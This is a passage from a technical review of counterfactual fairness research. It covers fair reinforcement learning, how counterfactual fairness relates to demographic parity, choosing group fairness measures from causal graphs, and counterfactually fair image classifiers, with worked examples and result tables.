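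FairPFN did well when this assumption held. Robertson and colleagues created 600 test datasets from six kinds of causal model. On 40% of them, no competing method was both fairer and more accurate, although some competitors had access to the true background variables or counterfactuals. One of these competitors averaged the predictions for the actual record and the true counterfactual record, much as Zhou and colleagues recommend. It had a lower error than the method that predicted from the background variables. FairPFN's larger errors occurred mainly on datasets with fewer than 250 records.

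On the law school and Adult data, changing the protected attribute altered FairPFN's predictions by less than 0.01 on average. No individual's prediction changed by more than 0.05 in the law school data or 0.2 in the Adult data. FairPFN's users don't have to choose a causal graph, but Robertson and colleagues had to assume graphs to calculate these figures, so the evaluation still depends on those assumptions.

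When the protected attribute had a cause, FairPFN behaved like an ordinary classifier and did not remove the attribute's influence. It also handles only one protected attribute at a time. When Robertson and colleagues protected race in the law school data, FairPFN's predictions correlated more strongly with sex than an ordinary predictor's did.

### Decisions that follow one another

Some systems make a series of decisions about the same person, and each decision affects what happens next. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time. In the PowerED study, a reinforcement learning system used patients' own reports of pain to choose each week whether a patient taking opioid painkillers would get a short automated call, a longer automated call or a call from a counsellor. Previous research suggests that Hispanic American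 patients often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons, so a policy that doesn't use ethnicity could still give them fewer calls from counsellors.

*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies rank matching week by week. Suppose a patient from group 1 reports a pain score of 4 in the first week, which is the 75th percentile for her group. The 75th percentile in group 0 is 6, so her counterfactual score is 6. In the second week she reports a 5, the 60th percentile among group 1 patients who had reported a 4 and received the same kind of call. Her counterfactual score is then the 60th percentile among group 0 patients who had reported a 6 and received that kind of call. The method does the same for the reward.

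The policy receives the patient's scores under every value of the protected attribute, in a fixed order. The training reward is the average of her rewards under each value, weighted by group size. If the counterfactuals are right, neither the scores nor the reward depends on her actual group, so any policy that a standard algorithm learns from them is counterfactually fair.

The method assumes that each score depends on one background number in addition to the person's group, previous scores and previous call, and that the score always rises with that number. An earlier method by Wang and colleagues made the stronger assumption that the background number is added to the score. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an athlete's performance, where better weather helps members of every group. The newer method's assumption fails if the same influence raises scores in one group and lowers them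 in the other. Errors can also accumulate, because each week's counterfactual depends on the previous week's.

This definition of fairness holds past actions fixed. If an earlier, unfair policy denied a patient calls from a counsellor because of her ethnicity, her counterfactual history also lacks those calls. The new policy therefore does not correct for the effects of that denial.

In simulations with 20 decisions per person, the method was fairer than every alternative except choosing actions at random, and it became fairer as the training data grew from 100 to 2,000 people. It also earned less reward than policies trained without regard to fairness. Zhang and colleagues then used data from 207 PowerED patients over 12 weeks. The table shows the estimated share of decisions that would have changed if the patient had belonged to the other group.

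| Policy | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the protected attribute | 45% | 46% | 66% | 35% |
| Leaves it out | 17% | 17% | 6% | 13% |
| Wang and colleagues | 14% | 18% | 7% | 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 11% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

For sex, leaving the attribute out worked slightly better than matching ranks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex may have little connection with the reported scores, in which case estimating counterfactuals only adds errors. The estimated total reward was between 56.9 and 57.5 for every policy, including one that chose calls at random, and the results typically varied by more than half a point between repetitions. We can therefore learn little from the PowerED data about how much fairness would reduce the reward. Nobody knows the patients' true counterfactuals, so Zhang and colleagues calculated the figures in the table with counterfactuals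 from their own method, which gives that method an advantage over the others.

### Testing against an invented truth

Researchers can check whether a method finds the right counterfactuals only on artificial data, where the true counterfactuals are known. In a fully synthetic test, the researcher invents the whole causal model. In a semi-synthetic test, the researcher fits part of the model to real records, so that the artificial people resemble real ones, and then generates each person's record under every value of A. Ma and colleagues generated semi-synthetic data for 101,570 law students. They scored each method by its accuracy minus a multiple of its unfairness, and their own method beat the alternatives by up to about 30%. They declined to rank methods on real data because the true counterfactuals are unobservable.

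Such tests can show that a method works when its assumptions hold, how many records it needs, and which of two methods makes better use of the same records. They can also reveal assumptions that a method depends on. For example, Wang and colleagues' method was less fair and less stable than Zhang and colleagues' when the simulated background numbers were not simply added to the scores. FairPFN stopped removing bias when the protected attribute had a cause.

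But the simulator's design determines ρ, which real data leave open. Most simulators generate a person's two records from the same background variables, with equations that keep ranks, so ρ is 1 by construction. On the test where women average 50 and men 60, rank matching would recover every woman's score as a man exactly in a simulation with ρ = 1. If ρ were 0.5, its typical error would be 12 points, as large as the standard deviation of men's scores. The artificial records would have the same distribution in both simulations, as would a semi-synthetic copy of any real dataset, so a perfect result in the first simulation is no evidence about which one resembles the world. Kaddour and colleagues consider this a general problem in causal machine learning, because its assumptions are often untestable and progress is therefore difficult to measure.

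Researchers can partly check generated counterfactuals against real data. If ignorability holds, women's counterfactual records should have the same distribution as men's actual records. Black and colleagues measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of generated and real features. For the law school data, it was 0.06 for the LSAT and 0.11 for GPA, on a scale from 0 to 1. A small gap suggests that the generated records look like those of real men. However, a method that reversed the ranking, giving the highest-scoring woman the lowest man's score, could pass this check equally well.

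## Equalising predictions between groups

Comparing the distributions of predictions in two groups requires only the records, although it cannot verify any individual's counterfactual. A designer might therefore require only demographic parity, which means that predictions have the same distribution in every group. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2023) argues that this would lose very little. It proves that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity if the background variables are independent of group. It also proves that a trivial change makes any predictor that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. This second result holds only because the paper lets the designer choose the causal model.

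### Why a fair predictor often satisfies parity

In the admissions example, a test score is X = 60 − 10A + U, and it is counterfactually fair to forecast a pass for anyone whose U is at least 0. If U has the same distribution in both groups, the college forecasts the same proportion of passes in each. Rosenblatt and Witter prove the general result as follows:

1. Start from the fairness equation for people in group a with features x: P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | x, a).
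2. Multiply both sides by the share of group a that has those features, and add up over all possible features. This gives P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | A = a).
3. If U is independent of A, the two groups have the same mix of background variables. The right-hand side is therefore also P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | A = a′).
4. The equation now has the actual predictions in group a on the left and the actual predictions in group a′ on the right. Their distributions are equal, which is demographic parity.

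Kusner and colleagues had noted the connection in an appendix in 2017. By their Lemma 2, a predictor satisfies parity if A and X determine every background variable it uses, and if any recorded features it uses are independent of A given those variables. The lemma also needs the background variables to be independent of A, which the example before it assumes. Parity can fail when A and X do not determine U. In the earlier example where the entrance test revealed talent only in group 0, FairLearning's averaged predictions had different distributions in the two groups, although talent was equally common in both.

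The proof depends on step 3. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that U and A are independent because no recorded variable causes U and, in every causal model they know of, nothing causes A. They add a moral argument that if background variables represent what a person can control, and those variables depended on race, then people's "worthiness" would depend on race.

Neither argument applies to a selected sample. In the earlier example of the college where people who score below 50 do not apply, every applicant from group 1 has U = 5, while half of those from group 0 have U = 5 and half have U = −5. The fair rule predicts a pass for all the applicants from group 1 and half of those from group 0. This violates parity because the weaker half of group 1 did not apply, and it implies nothing about the worth of either group. The only fair rules that satisfy parity here give strong and weak applicants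 the same chance of a predicted pass.

Fawkes and colleagues had proved a more exact version a few months earlier, as Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge. When ignorability holds in the general population, all truly counterfactually fair predictors satisfy parity in a dataset if and only if ignorability also holds among the people selected into it. Fawkes and colleagues also show that a predictor that is fair according to a causal model of the usual kind always satisfies parity on the data the model fits, even if the model's counterfactuals are wrong. They conclude that in many applications designers who aim for counterfactual fairness will achieve only demographic parity. This supports part of Rosenblatt and Witter's case, but it describes what happens when the causal model is wrong, not what the criterion requires.

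When the independence assumption does hold, a lack of parity shows that decisions are not counterfactually fair. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies parity for Berkeley's 1970s admissions if there are no hidden common causes. Berkeley admitted a larger share of men than of women, so on this assumption its decisions were not counterfactually fair. This is true even though the gap disappeared within departments, because the criterion counts the influence of sex on the choice of department. Equal admission rates would not have shown that the decisions were counterfactually fair.

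A fair predictor can also violate parity by using a feature that is correlated with A but not caused by it, which Lemma 1 allows. For example, a lender that treats neighbourhood as a non-descendant of race could use it in its predictions.

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, found a similar gap in image classifiers. They used an image editor to change the sex-related features of faces, such as facial hair and jawline, and had people discard the bad edits. They then trained a classifier to give the same answer about hair colour for both versions of a face. The share of answers that changed with the edit fell from 10.3% to 2.5%. But among people with the same actual hair colour, the largest difference between the sexes in how often the classifier gave a particular answer rose from 47 to 51 percentage points. Jung and colleagues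 suggest that such classifiers rely on traits like hair length, which is correlated with the edited features but not caused by them. (Their measure of group fairness was equalized odds, not parity.)

### Turning a prediction into a background variable

The proof in the other direction is short. Let Ŷ′ be a predictor that satisfies parity. Rosenblatt and Witter define a person's latent variable as the prediction itself, u = Ŷ′(x, a), and define a new predictor that outputs u. Because Ŷ′ satisfies parity, u is independent of A. The new predictor depends only on u, so changing A while holding u fixed leaves the prediction unchanged. By this reasoning the new predictor is counterfactually fair, although it gives each person the same prediction as Ŷ′.

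The argument leaves out differences within a group. Zhang and colleagues observe that a university could satisfy parity by admitting only the women who had faced fewer barriers. Suppose it admits the top 20% of each sex by test score, so the cut-off is 80 for men and 75 for women. Discrimination at school lowered Ana's score by 20 points but didn't affect Beth's.

| | Actual score | Score as a man | Actual decision | Decision as a man |
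|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 90 | Reject | Admit |
| Beth | 76 | 76 | Admit | Reject |

Both decisions depend on sex, although the university admits men and women at the same rate. Rosenblatt and Witter's construction would give Ana a latent variable of 0 and Beth a latent variable of 1, on the assumption that each would have had the same value if she had been a man. This assumption makes the decisions fair by definition, but it is false for both women.

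Silva calls the mistake reification, which here means treating a mathematical construct as a real cause. The proof does not show that the relabelled prediction affects anyone's test score, or that it would stay the same if their group changed.

Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge a limit to their result. They cite a 2022 theorem by Nilforoshan and colleagues, who showed that, for a given causal model, a predictor can satisfy parity and still violate counterfactual fairness. They explain that their own theorem concerns a designer who starts with only a predictor and may build a causal model of their choice. This qualification appears in the discussion of related work, but the paper's title and conclusion do not reflect it.

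We can extend their construction so that the chosen model also fits the data. Since the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, we can pair each person with someone from the other group who has the same prediction, and treat the partner's record as the person's counterfactual. Every predictor that satisfies parity is therefore counterfactually fair in at least one causal model that fits the data. But Silva points out that an adversary could pick another model that fits the data in which the predictor is unfair, as the coin-toss and normal-distribution examples showed. Whether the predictor is fair to real people depends on which model is true.

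Parity does not even limit the share of people whose prediction depends on their group. In the coin-toss example, that share could be anything from none to all. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of statistical independences is enough to limit it. They also prove that, when all variables are discrete, the fair models have measure zero among those that satisfy the independences. Roughly, a model picked at random from those that satisfy them would have no chance of being fair.

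### When parity is enough

In some cases, enforcing parity produces a counterfactually fair predictor. Suppose the college uses the formula from the section on multiple causal models, Ŷ = b(X + cA) + a constant, where c is a bonus for applicants from group 1. The average scores are 60 in group 0 and 50 in group 1, and the college can work out from these averages alone that parity requires c to be 10. Under the equation X = 60 − 10A + U, the formula then reduces to bU plus a constant, which is counterfactually fair.

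But the equation had to be right, and the averages could not confirm that. Silva gives a similar linear example and concludes that parity implies fairness under strong causal assumptions, but doubts that this makes a designer's work any easier.

Even with the correct equation, equal prediction rates would not make every predictor counterfactually fair. Suppose the college forecasts a pass for the top half of group 0 and the bottom half of group 1. Both groups have the same forecast pass rate, but under that equation each applicant would keep their rank in the other group, so changing their group would reverse their forecast. For a single test score, the prediction must also rise with the score in both groups.

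### Rescaling predictions within each group

Rosenblatt and Witter propose two simple ways to make existing predictions satisfy parity. Both find a person's position within their own group and then move that person to the equivalent position in the whole population.

The first procedure assumes that predictions in each group are normally distributed. If ȳ is a person's original prediction, the new one is

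ŷ = μ + σ(ȳ − μₐ)/σₐ,

where μₐ and σₐ are the mean and standard deviation in the person's group, and μ and σ are those of the population. Suppose the group has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and the population has a mean of 66 and a standard deviation of 12. A prediction of 70 is one standard deviation above the group's mean, so it becomes 66 + 12 = 78. If there is one other group of the same size, it must have a mean of 72 and a standard deviation of about 10.8. A prediction of 82.8 in that group also becomes 78.

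The other procedure uses percentiles and works for distributions of any shape:

ŷ = F⁻¹(Fₐ(ȳ)).

Here Fₐ gives the share of the person's group with a prediction no higher than ȳ, and F⁻¹ returns the prediction at the same percentile of the whole population, so someone at the 84th percentile of their group receives the prediction at the population's 84th percentile. The printed version of the procedure inverts the wrong function, applying Fₐ⁻¹ to a prediction when its input should be a percentile. Silva gives the correct form.

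Plečko and Meinshausen's method also matches percentiles, but it adjusts each feature in causal order before training. Rosenblatt and Witter adjust only the final predictions, which is quicker and requires no causal graph. The adjusted predictions are counterfactually fair if each person's original prediction would have had the same rank in the other group. If people's predictions in the two groups had a correlation of only 0.5, those with a rescaled prediction of 78 would have received 72 on average in the other group.

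### Should a fair predictor keep the order within a group?

Both procedures keep people in the same order within each group. Rosenblatt and Witter propose this as a goal in its own right and call it preserving group ordering. They argue that if one person does better than another under the same unfair conditions, that person should also do better once those conditions are gone. They also expect people to trust an algorithm more if it does not reorder members of the same group for reasons nobody can explain.

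Preserving the order within a group is reasonable if everyone in the group faces the same conditions. If each applicant from group 1 loses ten points, restoring those points does not change their order. But Ana lost more to discrimination than Beth did. A counterfactually fair predictor that averages each woman's actual score with the score she would have had as a man therefore reverses their order, giving Ana 80 and Beth 76. Preserving the order would leave Ana behind Beth because of the discrimination that the designer wanted to correct.

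Rosenblatt and Witter recognise that the two goals can conflict and give an example with two people. The protected attribute is height, and a coin toss decides which person is charming. The predictor favours charm in short people and a lack of charm in tall people. Each person has an even chance of success at either height, but changing both people's heights reverses their ranking. Silva objects that one person's charm depends on the other's, a kind of dependence that counterfactual fairness does not consider. Silva also finds it unclear which original ranking a fair predictor should preserve. If it is the ranking by actual outcomes, no predictor could reproduce it unless the recorded features and group completely determined the outcome.

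### The law school data again

Rosenblatt and Witter compared their procedures with Kusner and colleagues' three levels on the law school survey. They used linear regression throughout and divided the students into four groups by race and sex. To test for parity, they used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the students by predicted grade and compares the groups' average ranks. A small p-value means that differences this large would be unlikely if the groups had the same distribution.

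| Predictor | Test error | p-value for parity |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.881 | below 0.001 |
| "Level 1" | 0.933 | below 0.001 |
| Level 2 | 0.936 | 0.951 |
| Level 3 | 0.908 | below 0.001 |
| Rescaling, normal | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Rescaling, percentile | 0.921 | 0.998 |

Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that the rescalings outperform all three levels in fairness, accuracy and efficiency. The table does not support the claim about accuracy, because Level 3 has a lower error than either rescaling. The rescalings are more accurate than Level 2, and they don't require estimating a latent variable, which is slow. However, the fairness comparison measures parity, which the rescalings enforce by design. Rosenblatt and Witter also mistakenly read the p-values as the probability that the groups' distributions match. A high p-value means only that the test did not detect a difference, and the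 test can miss differences between distributions with similar average ranks.

The row for Level 1 reports a test of fairness through unawareness, not counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues had found no features in the law school data that their Level 1 could use, but Rosenblatt and Witter used every feature except race and sex. Silva calls the two approaches "diametrically opposite".

The Level 3 result is more informative. Rosenblatt and Witter tested the additive model's assumption that the error terms are independent of race and sex, and found that the errors differed between groups (p = 0.013 for GPA and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the LSAT). This is probably because subtracting a regression on race and sex removes differences in the averages but can leave differences in the spread or shape of the scores, or between combinations such as Black women and Black men.

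Rosenblatt and Witter present Level 3 as an algorithm that "ostensibly satisfies" counterfactual fairness while violating parity. Silva replies that this is meaningless if the causal model is wrong, because a predictor built on a wrong model need not be counterfactually fair. The violation of parity is evidence against the additive model. Kusner and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the assumptions of such a model imply parity, so data can refute them. Level 2 passed the parity test, but this does not confirm its account of what students would have scored in another group.

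### Why the rankings disagreed

Rosenblatt and Witter also picked 40 Black men at random from the survey and plotted how their ranking changed from one predictor to another. The unconstrained predictor and its two rescaled versions ranked them in the same order. The rankings from Levels 1, 2 and 3 differed greatly from that one and from each other. They found this surprising, and asked how algorithms that are fair by the same definition could make such different predictions about individuals.

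Silva answers that the first three were bound to agree, because rescaling a set of predictions does not change their order. The other predictors use different parts of the students' records, and these records are only weakly related to first-year grades. Any two predictors that use different information will then rank students differently, whether or not anyone has tried to make them fair.

To demonstrate this, Silva repeated the exercise without a counterfactually fair predictor. Silva applied the percentile rescaling to two rankings, one from the students' actual first-year grades and one from an ordinary regression. The two supposedly fair rankings still agreed poorly. The regression's order was therefore a poor guide to how the students actually did, which undermines the idea that a fair predictor should preserve that order.

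The instability can still do harm, even though Silva's experiment explains it. A law school that switched from Level 2 to Level 3 would change which Black applicants it admitted ahead of others, and it could not tell from its records or the predictors' accuracy which ranking treated them fairly.

### Parity among people of equal ability

Some later writers have accepted that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites the two theorems for this conclusion and rejects counterfactual fairness partly because of it.

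Generali Lince and colleagues agree with Silva that parity across whole groups is not enough. Their own condition, parity among people of equal ability, is stricter than overall parity when ability has the same distribution in every group.

In one artificial example, ability raises a feature in one group and lowers it in the other. A method that enforces overall parity gives the same prediction to people with high values of the feature in both groups, although their ability is high in one group and low in the other. This method equalised the groups' predictions but left a quarter of the original counterfactual unfairness. Enforcing parity at each level of ability removed the unfairness, but the error was about 18% higher.

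The results on the law school data depend on the method used to infer ability. The unconstrained predictor would score 1 in both columns of the table.

| Source of the ability variable | Constraint | Counterfactual unfairness | Violation of overall parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 model | Overall parity | 0.088 | 0.005 |
| Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 model | Parity at equal ability | 0.009 | 0.002 |
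| Variational autoencoder | Overall parity | 16.6 | 0.007 |
| Variational autoencoder | Parity at equal ability | 0.2 | 0.769 |

When ability was inferred with the Level 2 model, overall parity removed 91% of the unfairness, a good result for a method that doesn't use ability. When ability was inferred with the autoencoder, overall parity made the unfairness more than 16 times worse, although these are ratios, so the original unfairness may have been small. A predictor that used only the autoencoder's ability variable kept 69% of the parity violation, so that variable evidently differed between Black and White students. When inferred ability differs between groups, overall parity requires different predictions for students of equal ability.

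Parity is therefore a reasonable approximation to counterfactual fairness on this survey if the Level 2 model is right, but not if the autoencoder is. The survey does not record students' true ability, so the choice between the two models again depends on causal assumptions. The next table lists the assumptions under which one criterion implies the other.

| What one knows about a predictor | What follows | Assumptions needed |
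|---|---|---|
| It is counterfactually fair | It satisfies parity | Background variables are independent of A among the people in the data |
| It violates parity | It is not counterfactually fair | The same |
| It satisfies parity | It is counterfactually fair in some causal model that fits the records | None, if the designer may choose the model |
| It satisfies parity and uses A and a single score | It is counterfactually fair in the true model | Ignorability holds, everyone would keep their rank in the other group, and the prediction rises with the score in every group |

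## Choosing a group measure from the causal structure

Several group measures, including demographic parity, might stand in for counterfactual fairness, and Anthis and Veitch argue that the right one depends on how the data became biased. In their account, it is demographic parity if the recorded outcomes are wrong, equalized odds if the outcome affected who is in the data, and calibration if people's features affected who was included. An auditor who knew the source of the bias could compute a single group measure without estimating anyone's counterfactual.

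### Three sources of bias

Anthis and Veitch divide a person's features into two parts, which we can call W and Z. A does not cause W. It does affect Z, which has no other link with the outcome. Let S stand for whether a person is in the dataset. The three cases have the following graphs, where a dash means that either variable may cause the other:

- Measurement error: W — true outcome → Y ← A → Z
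- Selection on the label (the outcome): W — Y → S ← A → Z
- Selection on the predictors (the features): Y ← W → S ← A → Z

COMPAS is the example for measurement error. Suppose race does not affect whether a defendant reoffends but affects whether the police and prosecutors act on the offence. For illustration, suppose 30 of 100 defendants in each group reoffend, and the police record 15 of these offences in group 0 and 27 in group 1. A forecast that uses only W and correctly identifies all 30 reoffenders in each group is counterfactually fair.

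Selection on the label occurs, for example, when a hospital has laboratory results only for the people it tested. Sick people and richer people are more likely to be tested. Suppose a rich group and a poor group each have 1,000 people, of whom 200 are sick. The hospital tests 80% of the sick and 40% of the healthy in the rich group, and 60% of the sick and 10% of the healthy in the poor group. It predicts disease from a blood marker alone. The marker is positive in 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people, and wealth does not affect it.

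In an example of selection on the predictors, a bank has repayment records only for its own customers, and both financial circumstances and group affect who becomes a customer. Suppose that in both groups, 90% of people with high savings repay a loan and 60% of people with low savings do. Of 100 customers from each group, 50 in group 0 and 20 in group 1 have high savings. The bank predicts that those with high savings will repay.

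The table compares the two groups in each example, with group 0 or the rich group first.

| Source of bias | Positive predictions | Positive predictions among people with the same recorded outcome | Positive predictions that the records confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 30% and 30% | 18% and 4% (no recorded offence) | 50% and 90% |
| Selection on the label | 37% and 58% | 90% and 90% (sick) | 82% and 93% |
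| Selection on the predictors | 50% and 20% | 60% and 27% (repaid) | 90% and 90% |

All three predictors are counterfactually fair, and each satisfies only the measure that Anthis and Veitch assign to its source of bias. An auditor who required parity at the hospital would therefore reject a counterfactually fair predictor.

### Reading the measure from the graph

Their Theorem 2 gives the general rule, which relies on a standard way of reading independences from a graph. A path between two variables is open if it can carry a statistical association. A path is closed at any variable where two arrows meet, because sharing an effect does not make two causes related. Holding a variable constant opens a path whose arrows meet there and closes any other path through it. In the hospital example, wealth and illness are unrelated in the population, but among people who had a test, the poor are more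 likely to be sick, because the hospital tests few healthy poor people.

A counterfactually fair predictor depends only on W, so its group statistics depend on how W is related to A. For selection on the label, the derivation is as follows:

1. The only path between W and A is W — Y → S ← A.
2. Two arrows meet at S, but everyone in the data has the same value of S, so the path is open. W is associated with A, and a fair predictor will generally violate parity.
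3. Comparing people with the same Y closes the path, because it runs through Y. Among these people the predictions are independent of A, which is equalized odds.

Under measurement error, the arrows meet at Y instead, which closes the path, so a fair predictor satisfies parity. Equalized odds fails in the first row of the table because comparing people with the same recorded outcome would open the path.

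Theorem 2 states when each measure is equivalent to counterfactual fairness:

- Demographic parity: no open path connects A and W.
- Equalized odds: every path between A and W is either closed at some variable other than Y, or open and runs through Y.
- Calibration: every path between A and Y is either closed at some variable other than W, or open and runs through W.

Anthis and Veitch derive similar conditions for seven other measures, such as equal false positive rates.

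The calibration result needs a correction. The proof shows that the outcome is independent of group among people with the same W, but calibration concerns people with the same prediction. If the bank predicts that every customer will repay, its forecast is counterfactually fair, but 75% of the customers in group 0 repay and only 66% of those in group 1, so it is not calibrated. The same can happen whenever a forecast gives the same prediction to people with different chances of repaying. The result holds for a score equal to the chance of repayment given W.

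### Averaging over the protected attribute

Anthis and Veitch also propose a way to build a fair predictor. Train an ordinary predictor f on X and A, compute its prediction for the person under each value of A, and average the results:

P(A = 1) f(X, 1) + P(A = 0) f(X, 0).

Suppose the groups are equal in size and f gives a defendant a 40% risk with A = 1 and a 20% risk with A = 0. His fair prediction is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% = 30%.

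Zhou and colleagues' average, described earlier, uses the features the person would have had in the other group. This one uses the person's actual features both times, so it needs no counterfactuals. By Theorem 3, it is still fair if the association between A and Y is "purely spurious", meaning that once we know W and A, the person's other features don't help predict Y. An ideal f then doesn't depend on Z. If the defendant had been in the other group, only Z would have changed, so he would have had the same two risks and the same average.

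### Accuracy in an unbiased population

Zhou and colleagues prove that fairness usually reduces accuracy on the available data. Anthis and Veitch reply that a designer may care more about accuracy in a population without the data's bias. They prove (Theorem 1) that the most accurate fair predictor on data with selection bias is also the most accurate of all predictors in the population without that bias.

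For selection on the predictors, this is because selection does not change the chance of repayment at a given level of savings. An ordinary predictor with enough data would also learn that chance and ignore Z, so no correction is needed.

When selection depends on the label, the outcome must also be as common in the data as in the unbiased population. The hospital's data do not meet this condition, because 20% of all people are sick but 41% of those tested are. Among people with a positive marker, 86% of those tested are sick, compared with 69% in the whole population. The fair predictor would therefore greatly overestimate the risk for an untested person. Selection on the label usually changes how common the outcome is, because the outcome affects who is in the data. A hospital that knew the true rate of disease could correct for this.

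The theorem does not cover measurement error, where the predictor is trained on incorrectly recorded outcomes. In the COMPAS example, the two groups' recorded reoffending rates average 21%, although 30% of each group actually reoffend.

In all three graphs, A has no effect on the true outcome. The graphs therefore don't cover a loan applicant who is more likely to default because employers discriminate against her. The theorem gives no reason to think a fair forecast of her default would be the most accurate in any real population.

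### The experiment on the Adult data

Anthis and Veitch tested the averaging predictor on the Adult census data. They assigned each person at random to one of two invented groups, labeled by A. To create an unbiased population in which A affected one feature, they changed the recorded race of people with A = 1 to "Other" with a probability of 0.8. They then introduced each kind of bias in turn, trained predictors on the biased data, and measured the predictors' accuracy in the unbiased population.

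| Source of bias | Trained with A | Trained without A | Averaged | Trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 80.3% | 81.1% | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Selection on the label | 85.7% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Selection on the predictors | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 86.8% |

With measurement error, the averaged predictor was the least accurate of the three on the biased data, at 77.0% compared with 82.8% for the one that used A. In the unbiased population their order was reversed, but averaging recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the bias. With selection on the predictors, averaging made no difference, as the theory implies.

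The second table gives the averaged predictor's gap between the groups on each measure, in percentage points.

| Source of bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.05 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
| Selection on the label | 13.2 | 0.2 | 22.3 |
| Selection on the predictors | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

In each case, the gap is close to zero for the matching measure and much larger for the other two. This confirms that a fair predictor satisfies the matching measure when the assumptions hold, as they very nearly do here by design. The experiment did not test whether a predictor that satisfies the measure is fair, which is what an auditor would need to know.

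### When the link is not purely spurious

The term "purely spurious" comes from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), an earlier paper that Veitch co-wrote about whether changing an irrelevant part of a model's input changes its output. For instance, an actor's name in a film review should not affect the predicted sentiment. The name plausibly carries no information about the reviewer's opinion, but the equivalent claim about race or sex is much stronger, because it requires every feature that A affects to be useless for prediction within each group.

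The red car example does not meet this condition. Race and aggressiveness both affect whether someone drives a red car, so within each race the colour of the car still helps to predict accidents. With all coefficients set to 1, the regression on car and race gives X − A, which equals U and is counterfactually fair. If the groups are equal in size, averaging over A turns this into X − 0.5. An aggressive driver with U = 1 then gets a prediction of 1.5 if A = 1 and 0.5 if A = 0, so the averaged predictor is not counterfactually fair.

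The law school data have the same problem. Kusner and colleagues believe that race affects both GPA and LSAT scores, so neither belongs in W. For the link to be purely spurious, these scores would have to be unrelated to first-year grades among students of the same race. Anthis and Veitch acknowledge the assumption as a limitation and suggest that later work go beyond it.

### Hair length and the sex of a face

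Anthis and Veitch also assume that A has no causes in the model and shares no cause with the other variables. If A were correlated with something it does not cause, such as a neighbourhood that a lender treats as a non-descendant of race, an open path would connect A and W without running through Y. A fair predictor could then violate both parity and equalized odds.

Jung and colleagues found evidence of this in the study of edited faces described in the previous section. After a panel discarded the bad edits, 230 pairs of photographs remained for a classifier of blond hair and 144 for a classifier of smiling. A second panel judged that the apparent sex had changed correctly in 97% of the hair pairs and 99% of the smiling pairs.

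Training the hair-colour classifier on these pairs made it much fairer by the counterfactual test but did not reduce its violation of equalized odds. The violation rose slightly, but by less than the ordinary classifier's violation varied between training runs. Similarly, the share of the smiling classifier's answers that changed with the edit fell from 18.1% to 9.2%, while its equalized-odds gap rose from 7.7 to 8.7 points.

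Jung and colleagues attribute this to correlated features such as hair length. They prove that, in their causal model, a counterfactually fair classifier's equalized-odds gap cannot exceed its sensitivity to such a feature. For example, if changing hair length can alter the probability of an answer by at most 20 percentage points, the gap is at most 20 points.

To test the explanation, they marked by hand where to add or remove hair in 160 photographs, and an image-editing model made the changes. They also trained a third classifier to imitate the ordinary one, using the average of its internal responses to the original and edited faces. They expected the ordinary classifier to rely less on hair length because it could use signs of sex directly.

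| Hair-colour classifier | Answers that change with sex | Answers that change with hair length | Equalized-odds gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 15.3% | 47 points | 95.5% |
| Trained on pairs | 2.5% | 20.4% | 51 points | 94.1% |
| Trained to imitate | 4.4% | 10.9% | 13 points | 93.1% |

The results fit the explanation. Training on pairs discouraged the classifier from using signs of sex and made it rely more on hair length. The imitating classifier relied less on both cues, and its equalized-odds gap was far smaller.

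Whether hair length belongs in W depends on what it means to change someone's sex. Jung and colleagues change the face in a photograph and leave the hair as it is. If the change instead meant that the person had been born the other sex, their hair would probably be a different length because of custom, and hair length would be a descendant of A. A classifier that used it would then be counterfactually unfair, and its violation of equalized odds would not be surprising.

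### Effects that cancel because of training

The remaining assumption is faithfulness, meaning that causal effects never cancel exactly. If the graph is right, a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies whichever of parity or equalized odds matches the graph, even without faithfulness. An auditor who finds a clear violation of that measure can therefore conclude that the predictor is not counterfactually fair. Faithfulness is needed to show the converse, that a predictor satisfying the matching measure is counterfactually fair. Anthis and Veitch rely on the converse when they suggest that designers can achieve counterfactual fairness with existing tools for equalizing groups.

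For example, a program might predict reoffending under measurement error from whether a defendant has a steady job, which race does not affect, and whether he lives north or south of a river, which race does affect. Half the residents on each side have a steady job. The program marks people in the south without a steady job and people in the north with one as high risk. It therefore marks half of each racial group, whatever the racial mix on each side, and satisfies parity. But a defendant who would have lived across the river had he been of another race would then have received the opposite prediction.

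Faithfulness rules this program out because its independence from race results from two effects that cancel. The usual defence of the assumption is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence, with probability zero in a discrete or Gaussian model picked at random. This is a reasonable argument about nature, but training a predictor to satisfy parity means deliberately searching for settings that make the groups come out equal. Silva describes a linear predictor in which training sets the direct effect of A on the prediction to cancel its effect through X, and calls this "akin to creating an unfaithful distribution". The college's ten-point bonus is another example, since it was fair only because every applicant from group 1 had lost exactly ten points.

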